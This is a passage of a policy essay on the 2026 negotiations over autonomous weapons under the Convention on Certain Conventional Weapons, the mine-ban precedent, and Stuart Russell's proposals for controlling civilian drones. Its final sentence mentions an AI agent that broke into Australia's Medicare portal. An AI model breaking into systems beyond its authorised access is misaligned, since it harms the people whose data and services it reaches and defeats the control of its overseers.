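Before the conference, on 29 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The 2025 resolution had called only for work "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). At the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

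The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained. Belarus voted against even though it sponsors the resolution against new types of WMD, none of which has been invented yet.

The United States argued in a working paper that a non-binding text would be easier to revise as technology changes, and that states could apply it immediately without waiting for ratification. Both points are true of any voluntary guidelines, but governments are also free to ignore them. The United States also said that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia contended that existing law already governs these weapons, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

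The convention works by consensus, so either country could block a treaty mandate alone. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed account of the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account is not neutral. It describes how the majority gave up one phrase after another:

1. The proposed "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol".
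2. The presumption disappeared.
3. At about two in the morning, the text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The adopted mandate requires the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but leaves the instrument's nature open. The group is due to begin its first session on 1 March 2027. It must report in 2028 and recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol.

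Switzerland, which presided, called the new mandate a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss description is fair compared with the previous mandate. Since 2023 the group had only had to "consider and formulate" a "set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in UNODA, 2025), and now it has to write the instrument itself. But the majority still cannot overcome a veto, so the United States or Russia can block the report in 2028 or accept it only as voluntary guidelines.

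### Leaving the consensus behind

States that want a treaty don't have to wait for 2028. As a precedent, supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty moved to the General Assembly as soon as consensus failed. The 163 votes in October 2026 were more than that treaty received, but some states that voted for negotiations under the CCW might not support them elsewhere.

Anti-personnel mines are cheap and need no operator, and they are regulated without being classed as weapons of mass destruction. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could agree only to restrict them, so Canada invited willing governments to write a ban outside the convention, which they finished the following year. The ban has been a real success, and its members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

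The mine ban also shows how such a treaty can weaken. The largest military powers are not members, and some members have begun to leave. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines to defend their borders. A treaty against antipersonnel drones would probably face the same pressure. Ukraine could hardly give up a weapon that Russia kept, and its neighbours might reason the same way.

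A treaty without the main military powers would not limit the largest stockpiles. It would still stop manufacturers in member states from selling the banned weapons, and it might make those weapons less acceptable in other countries.

### Russell's proposals for civilian drones

A treaty between governments would also not cover people who build their own weapons. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), Russell saw no practical way to stop the spread of software that turns a civilian drone into an autonomous weapon, so he argued that governments should control the drones instead.

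Russell did not expect to stop small attacks. A few homemade autonomous drones would be about as dangerous as a few piloted ones, and he thought either might raise the toll of an atrocity from two figures to three. The measures are meant to keep anyone from assembling thousands. He compared them with the American limits on how much uranium a person may buy and with the checks that keep industrial chemicals out of weapons. He proposed that:

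- makers of civilian drones check who their customers are;
- drones refuse to fly in forbidden areas (geofencing) and contain a hardware kill switch;
- intelligence services watch for people who buy parts in bulk or set up assembly lines;
- professional societies in AI forbid their members to develop software that can choose to kill humans;
- makers of remotely piloted weapons leave out any connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit, so that new software cannot easily make them autonomous.

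The third measure is the most promising because it addresses quantity directly and doesn't affect ordinary buyers. But a group that wants 4,000 drones could avoid notice by ordering 40 from each of 100 shops. To detect this, somebody would have to combine the shops' sales records, across borders if necessary. Large orders can also be innocent. Russell himself notes that displays with more than 3,000 drones were becoming routine.

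Customer checks and geofencing work only for complete drones from cooperative manufacturers. The typical FPV drone in Ukraine is built from separate motors, frames and circuit boards, often with open-source flight software that its owner can change. In January 2025 the largest manufacturer, the Chinese company DJI, also replaced most of its geofencing restrictions in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss.

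Keeping the processor away from the firing circuit would help with a drone that shoots or sets off a shaped charge at a distance. It would do little about a drone that explodes on contact, as many of those in Ukraine do, because the software can set off the explosive just by flying the drone into a person.

Codes of conduct are the weakest of the five measures, because a single programmer can defeat them by ignoring them. Russell implies this himself, since he expects the software to spread anyway. Together, the five measures would still make a mass attack slower and easier to notice, and governments could adopt most of them without a treaty.

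He also wanted a treaty, arguing that none of this makes sense if armed groups can buy autonomous weapons directly from a manufacturer. His example, the Kargu in Libya, is doubtful, but the general point holds. Regulating hobby drones closes a smaller gap than stopping a state's arms industry from selling finished weapons to militias would.

### Large numbers, and software that is no weapon

The routes overlap less than one might expect:

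| Route | Large numbers | Non-State users | Civilian parts | Software that is no weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-arms rules and the Arms Trade Treaty | No limit | Indirectly, through export licences and stockpile security | No | No |
| Resolution 2370 | No limit | Terrorists only | Yes, for drones, but mostly as a request | No |
| A future CCW instrument | Perhaps a limit on the scale of an operation | Possibly armed groups in wars | No | No |
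| Russell's proposals | Yes, by watching bulk purchases | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these agreements between states caps how many weapons anyone may own, although Russell worries most about their number. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set such caps without the WMD label. It allowed NATO and the Soviet bloc 20,000 tanks each and also capped their artillery, armoured vehicles and aircraft. Inspectors checked the numbers, and the parties destroyed tens of thousands of weapons. Russia withdrew in 2023.

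Inspectors can count tanks because tanks are large, expensive and hard to mistake for anything else. They could count Shahed-sized autonomous drones in much the same way, but palm-sized ones would be much easier to hide. A ban on the whole type, as the ICRC proposes for autonomous weapons that target people, would not require counting. However, a software update could still turn permitted drones into banned ones.

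General-purpose AI models fall outside all four routes. The September elements call for states to guard against bias in AI models, but only in models that are part of a weapon. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had no warhead, drone parts or hostile owner, so none of the measures in the table would have applied to it, even if all of them had been in force.
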